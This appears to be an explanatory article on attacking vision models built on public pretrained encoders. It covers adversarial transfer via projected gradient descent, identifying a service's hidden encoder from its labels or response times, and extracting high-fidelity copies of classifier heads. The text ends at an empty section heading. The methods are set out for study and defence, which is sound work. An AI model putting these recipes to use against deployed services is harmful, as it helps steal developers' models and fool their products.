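# Transfer attacks and model extraction using knowledge of a model's pretrained encoder

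## How deployed models reuse pretrained encoders

A pretrained encoder is a neural network that turns an image into an embedding, which is either a single vector of numbers or a set of vectors, one for each small patch of the image. A few companies and research groups train encoders on very large image collections and publish the weights or sell access by the query. Other developers build models on top of these encoders, such as a classifier that names the species in a wildlife photograph or a vision-language model, which takes an image and a question and writes an answer.

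An attacker who knows which public encoder such a product uses already has a large part of its model, which helps with two kinds of attack. In a transfer attack, the attacker uses the public encoder to compute a misleading image and then submits it to the product. In model extraction, or model stealing, the attacker trains a copy of the product's model on its answers to queries.

### Why developers start from a public encoder

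Developers reuse pretrained encoders mostly because pretraining takes far more computation than fine-tuning. *DINOv2* (2023), which introduced a family of encoders from Meta, reports that one pretraining run of a large model took 22,000 GPU-hours, while fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k, a standard collection of labelled photographs, took 1,000. For the next generation, *DINOv3* (2025), Siméoni, Vo and colleagues trained an encoder with seven billion parameters and compressed it into smaller ones for general use. They reported state-of-the-art object detection and segmentation without changing the encoder's weights for either task.

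A small team can build an accurate model from an existing one. Fergus (2026), in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, took a French wildlife classifier with a DINOv2 encoder, replaced its output layer with one for 28 British classes, and trained the model for 48 minutes on a single GPU. On citizen-science photographs, the new model gave the exact species, or correctly reported an empty frame, for 88.8% of images. Classifiers from two much larger projects scored 56.5% and 59.0%, partly because they often return coarser labels such as "squirrel". Fergus then repeated the process, with no new data, on a version with a DINOv3 encoder, and accuracy rose to 90.6%.

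Gains like that encourage developers to use whichever public encoder is currently best. Fu, Sun and colleagues (2024) rely on this tendency in *Pre-trained Encoder Inference* when they assume that an attacker needs only a short list of candidate encoders, since most services will use one from a handful of reputable suppliers. The assumption is plausible, but they support it with argument and don't measure how often it holds.

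### Encoder and head

A downstream model, meaning the finished product, is a composition of two functions:

g(x) = h(f(x))

Here x is an image, f is the encoder and h is the head, the part that a developer trains for the task at hand. Fu and colleagues describe the usual procedure, in which the developer passes every training image through f and fits h to minimize its average error on the resulting embeddings. Users submit x and receive g(x) = h(f(x)), but they cannot see f or h. The head can be far smaller than the encoder. For example, a linear layer with 28 classes on an embedding of 1,024 numbers has 28,700 parameters, while the encoder may have 300 million.

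In this recipe the encoder is frozen, meaning that training doesn't change its weights. Full fine-tuning trains f and h together, starting f from the public weights. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared the two methods across ten cases in which some test images differ from the training images. On images like those in training, full fine-tuning averaged 85% accuracy and a new linear head on a frozen encoder averaged 83%. On the unfamiliar images, full fine-tuning averaged 59% and the frozen encoder 66%. So a developer may freeze the encoder to improve accuracy on unfamiliar images as well as to save compute. However, some specialised tasks often need partial or full fine-tuning, and the review *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) gives fine-grained tumour segmentation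 and rare-disease detection as examples.

Fergus used an approach between freezing the encoder and fine-tuning all of it. The new output layer was trained alone for five passes over the data, and then the last 4 of the encoder's 24 blocks were trained with it, at a learning rate a hundred times smaller.

### The three parts of a vision-language model

A vision-language model has the same structure, but its head is far larger. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (Lee, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) describes one such model. Its vision encoder, which has about 400 million parameters, outputs one vector for each patch of the image. A projector, a small network of 50 million parameters, converts each vector separately into the format the language model uses for words. The language model, GLM-5.2 with 743 billion parameters, then processes the converted patches and the user's question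 as a single sequence. In the notation above, f is the encoder and h is the projector plus the language model. Since h also takes the question q as input, the full model is g(x, q) = h(f(x), q).

The answer depends only partly on f. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions about images, GLM-5.2 scored 42.3% without the images and 56.8% with them, so the text alone accounted for a good share of the correct answers. The information that did come from the image was largely present before the language model processed it. Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe to tell object patches from background using only the projector's output, and it scored 0.96 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. All 78 layers of the language model raised this score by at most 0.03.

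LLaVA, an open family of vision-language models, follows the same plan. LLaVA-1.5-13B connects OpenAI's CLIP encoder, as originally published, to the language model Vicuna. *LLaVA-OneVision-2* (2026) still has an encoder, a two-layer projector and a language model, but the encoder is newer and has special handling for video.

Some vision-language models keep the encoder frozen during training, while others update it. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, built 210 vision-language models from 70 encoders and three language models, and kept the encoder frozen in all of them. The vision-language experiment in *Lngram* (2026) trains the projector first, then unfreezes the language model, and finally unfreezes the encoder for another five million samples. According to Lee and colleagues, most current models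 update the encoder and language model together. *LeVLJEPA* (2026), however, describes the frozen front end of a vision-language model as a main use of such encoders today. Both could be true if researchers freeze the encoder more often than companies do in their commercial models, but outsiders cannot easily check whether a closed product's encoder was frozen.

### How an attacker makes a misleading image

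An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model respond wrongly. In images, the change is often too faint for a person to notice. A perturbation budget, ε, limits how much each pixel value can change. Researchers often write it as a fraction of 255, the maximum brightness value in an ordinary image file. With ε = 8/255, a pixel value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128.

The standard way to spend that budget is projected gradient descent, which repeats one step many times:

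xₜ₊₁ = Proj(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)))

L is the quantity the attacker wants to raise, such as the classifier's error on the image. Its gradient ∇L gives the direction to change each pixel to raise L. The attacker moves every pixel by a small amount α in that direction, and Proj moves any pixel that has exceeded the budget back to its limit. With α = 2/255, the pixel at 120 might go to 122, 124, 126 and 128, and then stay at 128 even if a higher value would raise L further.

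The formula can be applied to the encoder alone, as in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025). There, L is one minus the cosine similarity (a measure of how nearly two vectors point the same way) between the embeddings of the original and altered images, so each step moves the altered image's embedding further from the original's. At the start the two embeddings are identical and the gradient is zero, so it helps to begin from a slightly randomised copy. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer can choose another image y that gets that answer and steer the embedding towards f(y) instead.

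The attacker does this computation on a model called the surrogate, and the attack transfers if the altered image also fools the target. Arakelyan and colleagues measure transfer as the share of altered test images that the target mislabels. This share includes images the target would mislabel anyway, so a target that mislabels 20% of clean images would score 20% with no attack.

What the attacker can compute depends on what the attacker knows. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks into three levels:

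- White-box: full knowledge of the system. For DeepFaune-UK, the classifier that Fergus published, anyone can download the trained model itself, so the encoder gives away nothing extra.
- Black-box: little or no knowledge beyond, perhaps, the ability to send queries. The attacker has to train a surrogate from the target's answers, or take some unrelated models and hope.
- Grey-box: anything in between. NIST's examples include an attacker who knows the feature representation. Arakelyan and colleagues set the minimum at knowing the pretrained encoder and its weights.

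One of the last two cases can turn into the other during an attack, because an attacker who starts with only a list of candidate encoders can often identify the right one by querying the product.

### Accuracy and fidelity of a copy

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) describes two motives for model extraction, theft and reconnaissance. In theft, the attacker wants the model without paying to develop it. In reconnaissance, the attacker wants a local copy to prepare other attacks, because they can see all of the copy's weights even when they can't see the target's.

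An attacker who copies a model may aim for accuracy or fidelity. Accuracy is the share of test inputs that the copy gets right. Fidelity is the share on which the copy and the target model give the same answer, right or wrong.

| Copy | Mistakes | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | the same two as the target | 80% | 100% |
| Second | none | 100% | 80% |
| Third | two, on images the target gets right | 80% | 60% |

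An attacker who wants to steal the model would choose the second copy. The first is better for reconnaissance because, as Jagielski and colleagues argue, adversarial examples transfer more often from a copy that matches the target closely. The first and third copies have the same accuracy, so accuracy alone cannot distinguish them.

### Why the encoder matters so much

Suppose an attacker finds an image x′ that the encoder f maps to the same embedding as a different image y, so that f(x′) = f(y). Then h(f(x′)) = h(f(y)) for every head h, so the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the head. Any classifier on that frozen encoder gives x′ and y the same label, whatever its classes and training data. A vision-language model that uses f answers any question the same way for both images, apart from any randomness in how it picks words.

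Many pairs of different images have almost the same embedding when the embedding is a single vector. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, which an encoder may compress into 1,024. Fu and colleagues report that images that look nothing alike can have almost the same embedding under one encoder, and that their embeddings no longer match under a different encoder. Comparing sizes does not settle whether such pairs are common for patch embeddings, because these can contain more numbers than the image. The CLIP encoder in LLaVA-1.5, for example, divides a 336-pixel image into 576 patches and produces 1,024 numbers for each.

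Under a tight perturbation budget, an attacker will usually have to settle for embeddings that are merely close. How far the argument survives depends on how steep the head is. A head has Lipschitz constant L (a new use of the letter) if its output never changes by more than L times the distance between two embeddings:

|h(u) − h(v)| ≤ L · ‖u − v‖

In a simple example, two developers train different linear heads on an encoder whose embeddings have two numbers, (a, b). Head A separates dogs from cats, and head B separates outdoor scenes from indoor ones. A positive score means "dog" for head A and "outdoors" for head B. The attacker starts with x, an image of a cat on a sofa, and changes it to move its embedding towards that of y, an image of a dog in a park.

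| Image | Embedding | Head A: a − b | Head B: 0.6a + 0.8b − 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, the original cat | (0.5, 1.5) | −1.0, cat | −0.5, indoors |
| y, the dog | (3, 1) | 2.0, dog | 0.6, outdoors |
| x′, the altered cat | (2.7, 1.4) | 1.3, dog | 0.74, outdoors |

The embeddings of x′ and y are 0.5 apart. For a linear head, L is the length of the weight vector, which is about 1.41 for A and exactly 1 for B. The scores of x′ and y can therefore differ by at most 0.71 under A and 0.5 under B, and the actual gaps are 0.7 and 0.14. Since y scores 2.0 under A and 0.6 under B, x′ must score above zero under both, so the same altered image fools both products even though the attacker examined neither.

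The guarantee fails when y lies near a head's decision boundary. If the first developer had set head A to answer "dog" only for scores above 1.5, y would still count as a dog, but x′, at 1.3, would still count as a cat. The bound is also of little use to an attacker when h is a deep network or a language model, because L can then be very large.

### What full fine-tuning changes

All of this assumed that the deployed encoder is exactly f. After full fine-tuning, it is a different function f̃, but the attacker has only the public weights and so still matches embeddings under f. Even a perfect match f(x′) = f(y) does not imply that f̃(x′) = f̃(y).

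If fine-tuning has moved the embeddings of x′ and y by at most δ each, the triangle inequality gives

‖f̃(x′) − f̃(y)‖ ≤ ‖f(x′) − f(y)‖ + 2δ

With δ = 0.3, the distance of 0.5 in the example could grow to 1.1. If the two heads keep the same weights and still give y the same scores, head A's score for x′ could differ from y's by at most 1.56, less than the 2.0 needed to reverse the answer. Head B's score could differ by up to 1.1, and its score for y is only 0.6 above zero, so the attack on B might still work but is no longer guaranteed.

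The drift is also uneven. Kumar and colleagues proved that fine-tuning a simple two-layer linear network changes features only along directions present in the training data and leaves perpendicular directions unchanged. In their experiments with deep networks, features also moved more for images like the training images than for unfamiliar ones. This is a problem for an attacker whose altered images resemble the product's everyday inputs, because fine-tuning has probably moved the embeddings of those images the most.

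The fine-tuning method also affects how much the encoder changes. When Kumar and colleagues trained the head first and then the whole network, features changed 10 to 100 times less than under ordinary fine-tuning. Fergus also trained the head first, then adjusted only the top sixth of the encoder's blocks. A fine-tuned product can therefore still have an encoder quite close to the public one.

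## Identifying the encoder hidden behind an image classifier

To use a public encoder against a product, attackers must first know which encoder the product contains. Fu and colleagues showed that a classifier's labels can be enough to identify the encoder. In their attack, Pre-trained Encoder Inference (PEI), the attacker lists candidate encoders and makes a set of test images for each. The images for a candidate should get much more predictable labels from a service that uses that encoder than from one that uses another.

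### Making images that match under one candidate

The attacker starts with an ordinary photograph y, the objective image. For each candidate encoder fᵢ, the attacker then looks for a different image x with nearly the same embedding, by minimizing the squared distance between the two:

Lᵢ(x) = ‖fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(y)‖²

The search begins from random noise and has no perturbation budget, because x doesn't have to look like y or anything else. A service that uses fᵢ will usually give both images the same label. If the service uses another encoder, the labels will agree only by chance or because the service gives the same label to most images it can't recognize.

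An attacker who has downloaded a candidate's weights can minimize Lᵢ by ordinary gradient descent. Fu and colleagues assume less. Their attacker can only send images to each candidate and receive embeddings, as a customer of a paid encoder service would, and so has to estimate the gradient by trial. At each step the attacker picks S random directions u₁, …, u_S, moves the image a small distance r forwards and backwards along each one, and compares the losses:

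∇Lᵢ(x) ≈ (d/S) · Σₛ [(Lᵢ(x + r·uₛ) − Lᵢ(x − r·uₛ)) / 2r] · uₛ

Here d is the number of pixel values in the image. Directions along which the loss changes a lot get a large weight in the sum. The attacker moves the image against the estimated gradient and repeats.

Fu and colleagues used 100 directions and 200 steps. The images in the paper's first version were 64 by 64 pixels, so d was 12,288 and 100 directions covered very little of the space. The estimate was rough but still good enough in most cases. The attack on one service worked about as well with 25 directions as with 100, but for another service the true encoder stood out more clearly as the number of directions rose.

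### From matching labels to a named encoder

The attack uses ten objective images, which Fu and colleagues drew at random from a public photo collection. In the 2025 revision of the paper, they made five synthetic images per candidate encoder to match each objective image, giving 50 for each candidate. The PEI score of candidate i, written ζᵢ, is the share of its 50 images that get the same label from the service as their objective image. With six candidates, the attack needs only 310 queries, for the 300 synthetic images and the ten objective images.

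The attacker then compares each score with the whole list:

zᵢ = (ζᵢ − ζ̄) / s

where ζ̄ is the mean of the N scores and s is their sample standard deviation (the version that divides by N − 1). If exactly one candidate has a z above 1.7, the attack names it as the hidden encoder. Otherwise the attack names none.

The paper's first version, which used 200 images per candidate, includes a clear case and a narrow one. Both services contain Microsoft's ResNet-50. One sorts the small photographs in CIFAR-10 into ten classes, such as "truck" and "frog", and the other reads digits in SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers.

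| Candidate | CIFAR-10 score | z | SVHN score | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 (Hugging Face) | 2.0% | −0.56 | 20.5% | −0.21 |
| ResNet-50 (Hugging Face) | 15.5% | 0.03 | 19.0% | −0.40 |
| ResNet-34 (Microsoft) | 0.5% | −0.62 | 21.5% | −0.08 |
| ResNet-50 (Microsoft), the true encoder | 60.5% | 1.99 | 35.5% | 1.74 |
| MobileNetV3 | 3.5% | −0.49 | 24.0% | 0.25 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 7.0% | −0.34 | 12.0% | −1.31 |

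The method compares each candidate's score with the others' because the rate of accidental matches varies so much between services. Every wrong candidate scored between 36% and 40% on a CIFAR-10 service that used Microsoft's ResNet-34, while all five wrong candidates scored exactly 20% on one that used CLIP. They would score 20% if the service gave every synthetic image one default label and also gave that label to two of the ten photographs.

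### Results on 18 services

In the revised experiment, Fu and colleagues combined the six encoders in the table with three datasets, CIFAR-10, SVHN and Food-101. For each of the 18 combinations, they froze the encoder and trained a three-layer head on its embeddings. PEI correctly identified the encoder in 16 cases and named none in the other two.

Both failures were on SVHN. In one, the service used MobileNetV3, which had the lowest score of the six candidates. The digit task suits this attack poorly because the objective images are everyday scenes. A head trained only to distinguish digits has no sensible label for a bus or a dog, so small differences between embeddings may decide which digit it returns. The SVHN services were also less accurate, at 61% to 83%, while the CIFAR-10 services all scored above 90%.

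The outcome depends partly on the particular head. Fu and colleagues retrained the head five times for each of the 18 combinations and attacked all 90 resulting services. PEI again named no wrong encoder. In 16 combinations, at least four of the five heads gave the same outcome, either the correct name or no name. In the other two, which paired SVHN with Microsoft's ResNet-34 and with MobileNetV3, success varied between training runs. On two CIFAR-10 services, each candidate's z was almost the same whether the head had one, two, three or four layers. This fits the argument that any head gives two images with the same embedding the same label.

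All of these services had their true encoder on the attacker's list. Fu and colleagues then removed the true encoder from the list for each of the six CIFAR-10 services, leaving five candidates, so the correct answer was "none". PEI returned "none" for five services and a wrong encoder for the sixth.

The paper's first version reported a better result, with the correct encoder named in all 24 image services. It covered the same three datasets and STL-10, another collection of photographs in ten classes. It also used 200 images per candidate instead of 50, which probably helped on SVHN, where MobileNetV3 scored 26% on its own service and the other candidates scored between 18.5% and 21%. With 50 images, the sampling error on a score of 26% is about 6 percentage points, enough to hide a gap of that size.

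### What the attack costs

Nearly all the expense comes from making the images, before the attacker sends anything to the target. For one candidate, the revised attack needs

10 objective images × 5 copies × 100 directions × 200 steps = 1,000,000 queries

which costs about $100. The first version made 20 copies of each objective image. By the same count it needed 4 million queries, and Fu and colleagues put its price at no more than $400 per candidate. These counts allow one query per direction, but the two-sided formula above needs two, so the real bill could be twice as high.

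Even at double the price, a list of six encoders would cost $1,200, and the attacker could reuse the images against any number of services, whatever their tasks. The price applies only to encoders that a company sells by the query. All six encoders in the experiment are free to download, so an attacker could run them locally, compute exact gradients and pay no query fees.

### How little evidence can pass the threshold

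Fu and colleagues base the threshold of 1.7 on the assumption that the scores of wrong candidates are roughly normal. A normal variable lies more than 1.7 standard deviations above its mean 4.45% of the time, and they give this figure as the attack's false-positive rate. However, the attack calculates the mean and standard deviation from the same few scores that it is testing, which changes the distribution of z.

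For one thing, z has a ceiling. Let D be the distance of the top score above the mean. The other N − 1 scores must then lie below the mean by D in total, and the standard deviation is smallest when they share this equally, each lying D/(N − 1) below. Therefore

(N − 1)·s² ≥ D² + D²/(N − 1) = D²·N/(N − 1)

and so

z = D/s ≤ (N − 1)/√N

The maximum possible z is 2.04 with six candidates, 1.79 with five, and 1.5 with four. The rule therefore can never identify the encoder from a list of four, even if the service treats all 50 of one candidate's images exactly like their objective images and none of the other candidates' images that way. An attacker who had narrowed the list to four would have to add implausible candidates to get an answer.

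A z at the ceiling also doesn't show how large the gap is. The top candidate reaches the ceiling whenever all the other scores are equal, so 50 matches against none and one match against none both give 2.04. For the Food-101 service with CLIP in the revised experiment, one CLIP image out of 50 got the same label as its objective image, and no other candidate had any matches. PEI identified CLIP with the highest possible z, and this counts as one of the 16 successes. The wrong answer in the removal test also came from a single match in 50. The other four candidates had none, and z was 1.79, the ceiling for five candidates.

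If just one of the 300 synthetic images matches by chance, the rule will still name an encoder. That name will be right one time in six if the image is equally likely to belong to any of the six candidates.

So the 4.45% does not describe the attack as a whole. Even if the scores really were independent and normal, the chance of a false alarm would depend on the length of the list:

| Candidates, all wrong | Highest possible z | Chance that some candidate passes 1.7 |
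|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.50 | 0% |
| 5 | 1.79 | 3.3% |
| 6 | 2.04 | 12% |
| 7 | 2.27 | 18% |

The ceiling makes it harder for any single candidate to pass, with a chance of about 2% when there are six, but each added candidate is another that could pass. In this model, going from six candidates to seven, the number Fu and colleagues used when they applied PEI to LLaVA, raises the risk of a false alarm, although they expected more candidates to make the test more robust. Requiring that only one candidate pass does not reduce this risk, because two cannot both exceed 1.7 on a list of eight or fewer.

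Real scores are not normally distributed, and the published ones give a more direct estimate. Deleting the true encoder's score from each of the 24 image services in the first version and recalculating z from the other five scores leads the method to name a wrong encoder for four of the services. The same would happen in the revised version for the Food-101 service with Hugging Face's ResNet-50, where the remaining scores are 8%, 2% and three zeros, which give the top candidate a z of 1.73.

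In three of the four errors from the first version, the rule mistakes one company's ResNet-50 for the other's, with match rates of 22%, 37.5% and 41%, while the other candidates score 13% or less. These three errors are not just chance, since the two encoders apparently embed some images alike. The fourth error is based on one match in 200, so it could be chance.

An attacker could fix much of this by looking at the match counts as well as z. In the first version, CLIP got 19 matches out of 200 on its Food-101 service, and no other candidate got any. The rule gives this result the same z as one match out of 50, although it is far stronger evidence.

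### An earlier attack with a stricter test

Matching embeddings is an older idea than PEI. In *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2021) minimized the same kind of distance, using exact gradients from downloaded weights. They built 126 services from every combination of seven encoders, six datasets and three heads. Using only the services' final labels and 100 image pairs per candidate encoder, the attack identified the encoder behind all 126 services. Two of the seven encoders were copies of AlexNet, an early image network, trained by different groups, so the method could distinguish encoders with the same architecture but different weights.

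Their rule picks the candidate with the highest match rate, as long as that rate reaches a minimum. The minimum is 30%, or 1.5 divided by the number of classes if that is higher, so a service with two classes requires 75%. When the true encoder was missing from the list, the rule correctly named none for 13 of 18 services. For models that the researchers had trained from scratch, without a public encoder, it correctly named none in 31 of 36 cases. In total, the rule wrongly named an encoder in 10 of 54 cases, slightly worse than PEI's 4 of 24.

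A fixed minimum score can also reject correct answers when a service has many classes. In the first version of PEI, the true encoder scored above 30% for only one of the six Food-101 services, so this rule would have rejected five correct answers.

Chen and colleagues traced many accidental matches to default labels. At the extreme, a service that returns "1" for every image gives every candidate a perfect score. They therefore find the most common label among the matches, discard every match with that label, and count the rest. At a significance level of 1%, at least seven matches must remain, because the chance that seven fair coins all land heads is about 0.8%, while for six coins it is about 1.6%. If fewer remain, the attacker sends more images or gives up.

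With ten pairs per candidate, the simple rule was right for 95% of the 126 services. The stricter test accepted only 32 of the rule's answers, all of them correct. With 50 pairs, the stricter test accepted 125, again all correct. The difference in accuracy was largest when the attacker had no real photographs and used random noise as objective images. In that case, with 100 pairs, the simple rule identified 65% of encoders, while the stricter test accepted 41 answers, all correct.

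A single match, such as the one that identified CLIP on Food-101, would fail this test because removing the most common label leaves no matches. The test compares the service with a random classifier, so it helps keep default labels from misleading an attacker but does much less to prevent confusion between two similar encoders. The reported figures for the stricter test also cover only services whose encoder was on the list.

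Images made for the wrong encoder produced far fewer matches when the service had more classes. Chen and colleagues tested services containing VGG16 with images made for its close relative VGG19. Between 66% and 86% of pairs matched on services that only separated dogs from cats, compared with 4% to 13% on services with 100 classes. Pairs are less likely to match by chance when there are more possible labels, which is consistent with PEI's near-zero scores for wrong candidates on Food-101.

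This kind of attack also needs its images to reach the encoder mostly intact. Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker knows how the service resizes and prepares images, either from its documentation or by reverse engineering. *Steal the Patch Size* (July 2026) shows that this is realistic for vision-language models, describing how to recover a deployed model's patch size and image preparation from ordinary queries. Some defences against PEI disturb the images before they reach the encoder.

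Fu and colleagues kept every encoder frozen, so they did not test PEI on a fine-tuned service. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned some of their encoders by unfreezing the last one to five blocks. Identification generally became less accurate as more of the network changed, most of all for ResNet18, MobileNetV2 and DenseNet121. These networks contain batch normalization layers, which keep running averages of the data that pass through them. Chen and colleagues suspect that updating these averages on new images shifted the embeddings.

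### Identification from wrong answers and response times

Shukla, Alam and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing the Invisible*, tried a different method on models in which every layer could change during fine-tuning. Instead of matching embeddings, they used the fact that an adversarial example often fools several models into giving different wrong labels. One network might label an altered picture of a ship as a truck, while another labels it as a bird. A service's labels for a few such pictures could together reveal which network it uses.

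The researchers fine-tuned each of 27 pretrained models 15 times on CIFAR-10. Twenty-five of the models were convolutional networks, such as ResNet and VGG, and two were vision transformers. For each architecture, the researchers used ten of the fine-tuned versions to build a profile and the other five as targets, which gave 135 targets in total. The attack has two stages.

The attacker first measures how long the target takes to answer. Larger networks generally take longer, so the attacker keeps only architectures whose recorded range of response times includes the target's. The correct architecture stayed on the shortlist for 98.5% of targets.

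Next, from a pool of 1,000 adversarial images, the attacker picks the five on which the shortlisted architectures disagree most. For each image, the service returns the five most likely labels with their probabilities. The attacker compares these probabilities with the average for each architecture, and the closest architecture gets that image's vote. The attacker takes the architecture with the most votes as the answer.

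This procedure identified the correct architecture for 88.8% of the 135 targets on average, and for 92.6% in the best run. A random guess would be right 3.7% of the time. The procedure uses about 15 queries (ten timings and five images), compared with 310 for PEI.

The low query count depends on knowledge that a PEI attacker doesn't need. The attacker must have data like the target's training data and fine-tune 270 models to build the profiles, then repeat this for a service with a different task. The service must also return probabilities as well as labels. The timings are an even bigger problem, because Shukla and colleagues ran all their experiments on one kind of processor. Someone attacking a commercial service would not know its hardware, how busy it was or how long requests waited in a queue, and any of these could move the response time into another architecture's range.

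The attack also always chooses from the shortlist, and the experiment included no target from outside the 27, so there is no false-positive rate to compare with PEI's. The experiment did not test whether the attack can distinguish two sets of pretrained weights for the same architecture. An attacker who wants to match embeddings needs the actual weights, so knowing that a service uses some ResNet-50 is less useful than knowing whose ResNet-50 it uses.

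Shukla and colleagues call their method model extraction, but the 88.8% is how often it identified the architecture correctly. They did not train a copy of any target, so they report no accuracy or fidelity for one.

### How owners trace their own models

The company that trained an encoder may also want to know who is using it. Chen and colleagues suggested using their attack as a forensic tool for this. Geng, Yang and colleagues (2026) built such a tool in *UniReFP* for a harder case, in which someone takes the encoder out of a stolen model, attaches a head for a different task and fine-tunes the result. The owner then can't simply compare the two models' labels, because the original might classify whole images while the suspect model draws boxes around objects.

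The encoder's owner prepares ten groups of ten images and adjusts the images in each group until the protected encoder, with a classifier attached, outputs the same set of object classes for every image in the group, while unrelated models output varying sets. To test a suspect model, the owner lists the classes in each of its outputs and measures how well the lists agree within each group. Since the owner is looking for one known encoder and can try the images on unrelated models beforehand, the result doesn't depend on how a few other candidate encoders score.

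Geng and colleagues tested 18 combinations of dataset, original task and new task, each with 50 reused models and 50 independent ones. They measured success by the chance that a reused model scores higher than an independent one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That chance was above 0.8 in every combination and at least 0.97 in 13 of them. Traces of an encoder can evidently survive some fine-tuning, since all the reused models had been through some for their new tasks.

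Distillation, which trains a new model to imitate the protected one's answers, removed most of these traces. UniReFP scored below 0.8 in eight of nine distillation tests and did worse than guessing in three.

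## Copying a classifier whose encoder is known

An attacker who has identified a service's encoder can download it and train only a new head. Fu and colleagues measured how much this improves a copy. They attacked the three services that combine Hugging Face's ResNet-50 with a head for CIFAR-10, SVHN or Food-101. PEI had correctly identified the encoder in all three. The attacker sends each service 50,000 ImageNet photographs and trains a copy to reproduce the service's outputs.

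They trained three copies of each service: a new head on the correct ResNet-50, a new head on CLIP ViT-L/14 (as if the attacker had guessed the wrong encoder), and a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. They ran the attack once against services that return a score for every class and once against services that return only the top label.

| Service | Copy | Accuracy, full scores | Fidelity, full scores | Accuracy, labels only | Fidelity, labels only |
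|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Correct encoder | 91.48% | 98.16% | 89.38% | 92.80% |
| CIFAR-10 | CLIP | 77.35% | 73.69% | 72.89% | 69.12% |
| CIFAR-10 | From scratch | 19.41% | 19.38% | 15.84% | 15.82% |
| SVHN | Correct encoder | 55.80% | 62.02% | 26.61% | 28.48% |
| SVHN | CLIP | 8.60% | 8.16% | 7.38% | 7.00% |
| SVHN | From scratch | 14.54% | 14.25% | 12.14% | 11.89% |
| Food-101 | Correct encoder | 62.61% | 76.35% | 49.10% | 54.71% |
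| Food-101 | CLIP | 29.62% | 24.14% | 23.99% | 20.48% |
| Food-101 | From scratch | 2.40% | 2.49% | 3.63% | 3.65% |

Fu and colleagues report a gain of 2 to 20 times over a copy trained from scratch, but on Food-101 with full scores, the correct encoder gives 26 times the accuracy and 31 times the fidelity. The smallest ratio in the table is 2.2, for SVHN accuracy with labels only.

The ratios are this large mainly because the copy trained from scratch is so poor. Random guessing among 101 dishes would match the Food-101 service 1% of the time, and the ResNet-18 matched it 2.5% of the time. The ResNet-18 was also trained for only about 13 passes over the data. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) trained a small network from scratch on a CIFAR-10 classifier's labels for synthetic images. The network agreed with the classifier on 23.6% of test images after 1,000 queries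 and on 51.0% after 45,000. By comparison, the ResNet-18 reached 15.8% with 50,000 labels.

CLIP is a tougher comparison. On CIFAR-10 with full scores, the copy built on the correct encoder disagrees with the service on 1.84% of test images, while the copy built on CLIP disagrees on 26.31%, about 14 times as many.

### Copying the mistakes too

The copy on the correct encoder also repeats most of the CIFAR-10 service's mistakes. Fidelity includes shared mistakes, and the two models can't both be right more often than the copy is right, so

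share of images with the same wrong answer ≥ fidelity − accuracy of the copy

With full scores, this is 98.16 − 91.48 = 6.68% of test images. The service mislabels 8.12%, so the copy repeats at least 82% of the service's mistakes.

Copies usually reproduce a target's mistakes much less reliably than its correct answers. Oliynyk and colleagues copied three CIFAR-10 classifiers using labels for 45,000 of the original training images. Even copies with the same architecture as their targets reproduced only 21% to 51% of the targets' wrong answers, compared with 95% to 98% of the targets' correct ones. They concluded that a target's accuracy limits the fidelity of a copy.

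The copies built on the correct ResNet-50 exceed that limit on two services. Their fidelity is 98% on CIFAR-10 and 76% on Food-101, while the services' accuracy is 92% and 69%. Access to full scores probably explains part of this, because with labels only, the lower bound on the share of CIFAR-10 mistakes that the copy reproduces falls from 82% to 42%.

### Why a head is easy to copy

Suppose the head is a single linear layer, such as head B in the earlier example, which scores an embedding (a, b) as 0.6a + 0.8b − 2. The attacker knows the encoder but not the weights, 0.6 and 0.8, or the bias, −2. Three images with embeddings (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) get scores of −2, −1.4 and −1.2. The first score is the bias, and subtracting it from the other two gives the weights.

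In *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models*, Zanella-Beguelin, Tople and colleagues (2021) used this kind of algebra against text classifiers that add one private layer to a public encoder. When the encoder was frozen, they obtained a high-fidelity copy from a small number of queries that looked like normal use. They point out that the attacker only needs to know the embeddings, not choose them, and can compute them with the public encoder.

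The method also works if the service returns probabilities instead of raw scores. For classes i and j with weights w and offsets b,

log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = (wᵢ − wⱼ) · f(x) + (bᵢ − bⱼ)

The usual ResNet-50 embedding has 2,048 numbers, so 2,049 suitable images would determine a linear head, apart from rounding and a constant that doesn't affect any answer.

Each head in Fu and colleagues' experiment has three layers, so the attacker has to train a copy of it instead of solving for its weights. For ten classes, such a head has about 1.3 million parameters, while the encoder has more than 23 million. The head is also much shallower. Jagielski and colleagues cite a proof that the number of examples needed to copy a random network grows exponentially with its depth, for a broad class of learning methods that includes gradient descent. Trained networks aren't random, so the proof is only suggestive here,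 but an attacker who knows the encoder has dozens fewer layers to copy.

A head on CLIP has to reproduce the service's answers from CLIP's embeddings instead of ResNet-50's. If CLIP gives two images nearly the same embedding and ResNet-50 does not, the head will struggle to tell them apart even where the service does.

This probably explains the SVHN result, where the CLIP copy did slightly worse than guessing among ten digits. The digit the service returns for an everyday photograph may depend on details of the ResNet-50 embedding that have little to do with what the picture shows. On CIFAR-10, the service presumably labels most trucks "truck", and CLIP can learn that from what the pictures show.

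CLIP lost even though it was the better encoder. When Fu and colleagues trained heads on the real data, CLIP reached 98.1% on CIFAR-10, 82.6% on SVHN and 94.7% on Food-101, compared with 91.9%, 67.2% and 68.7% for ResNet-50. In this experiment, having the same encoder as the target mattered more than having a good one.

### What label-only answers cost the attacker

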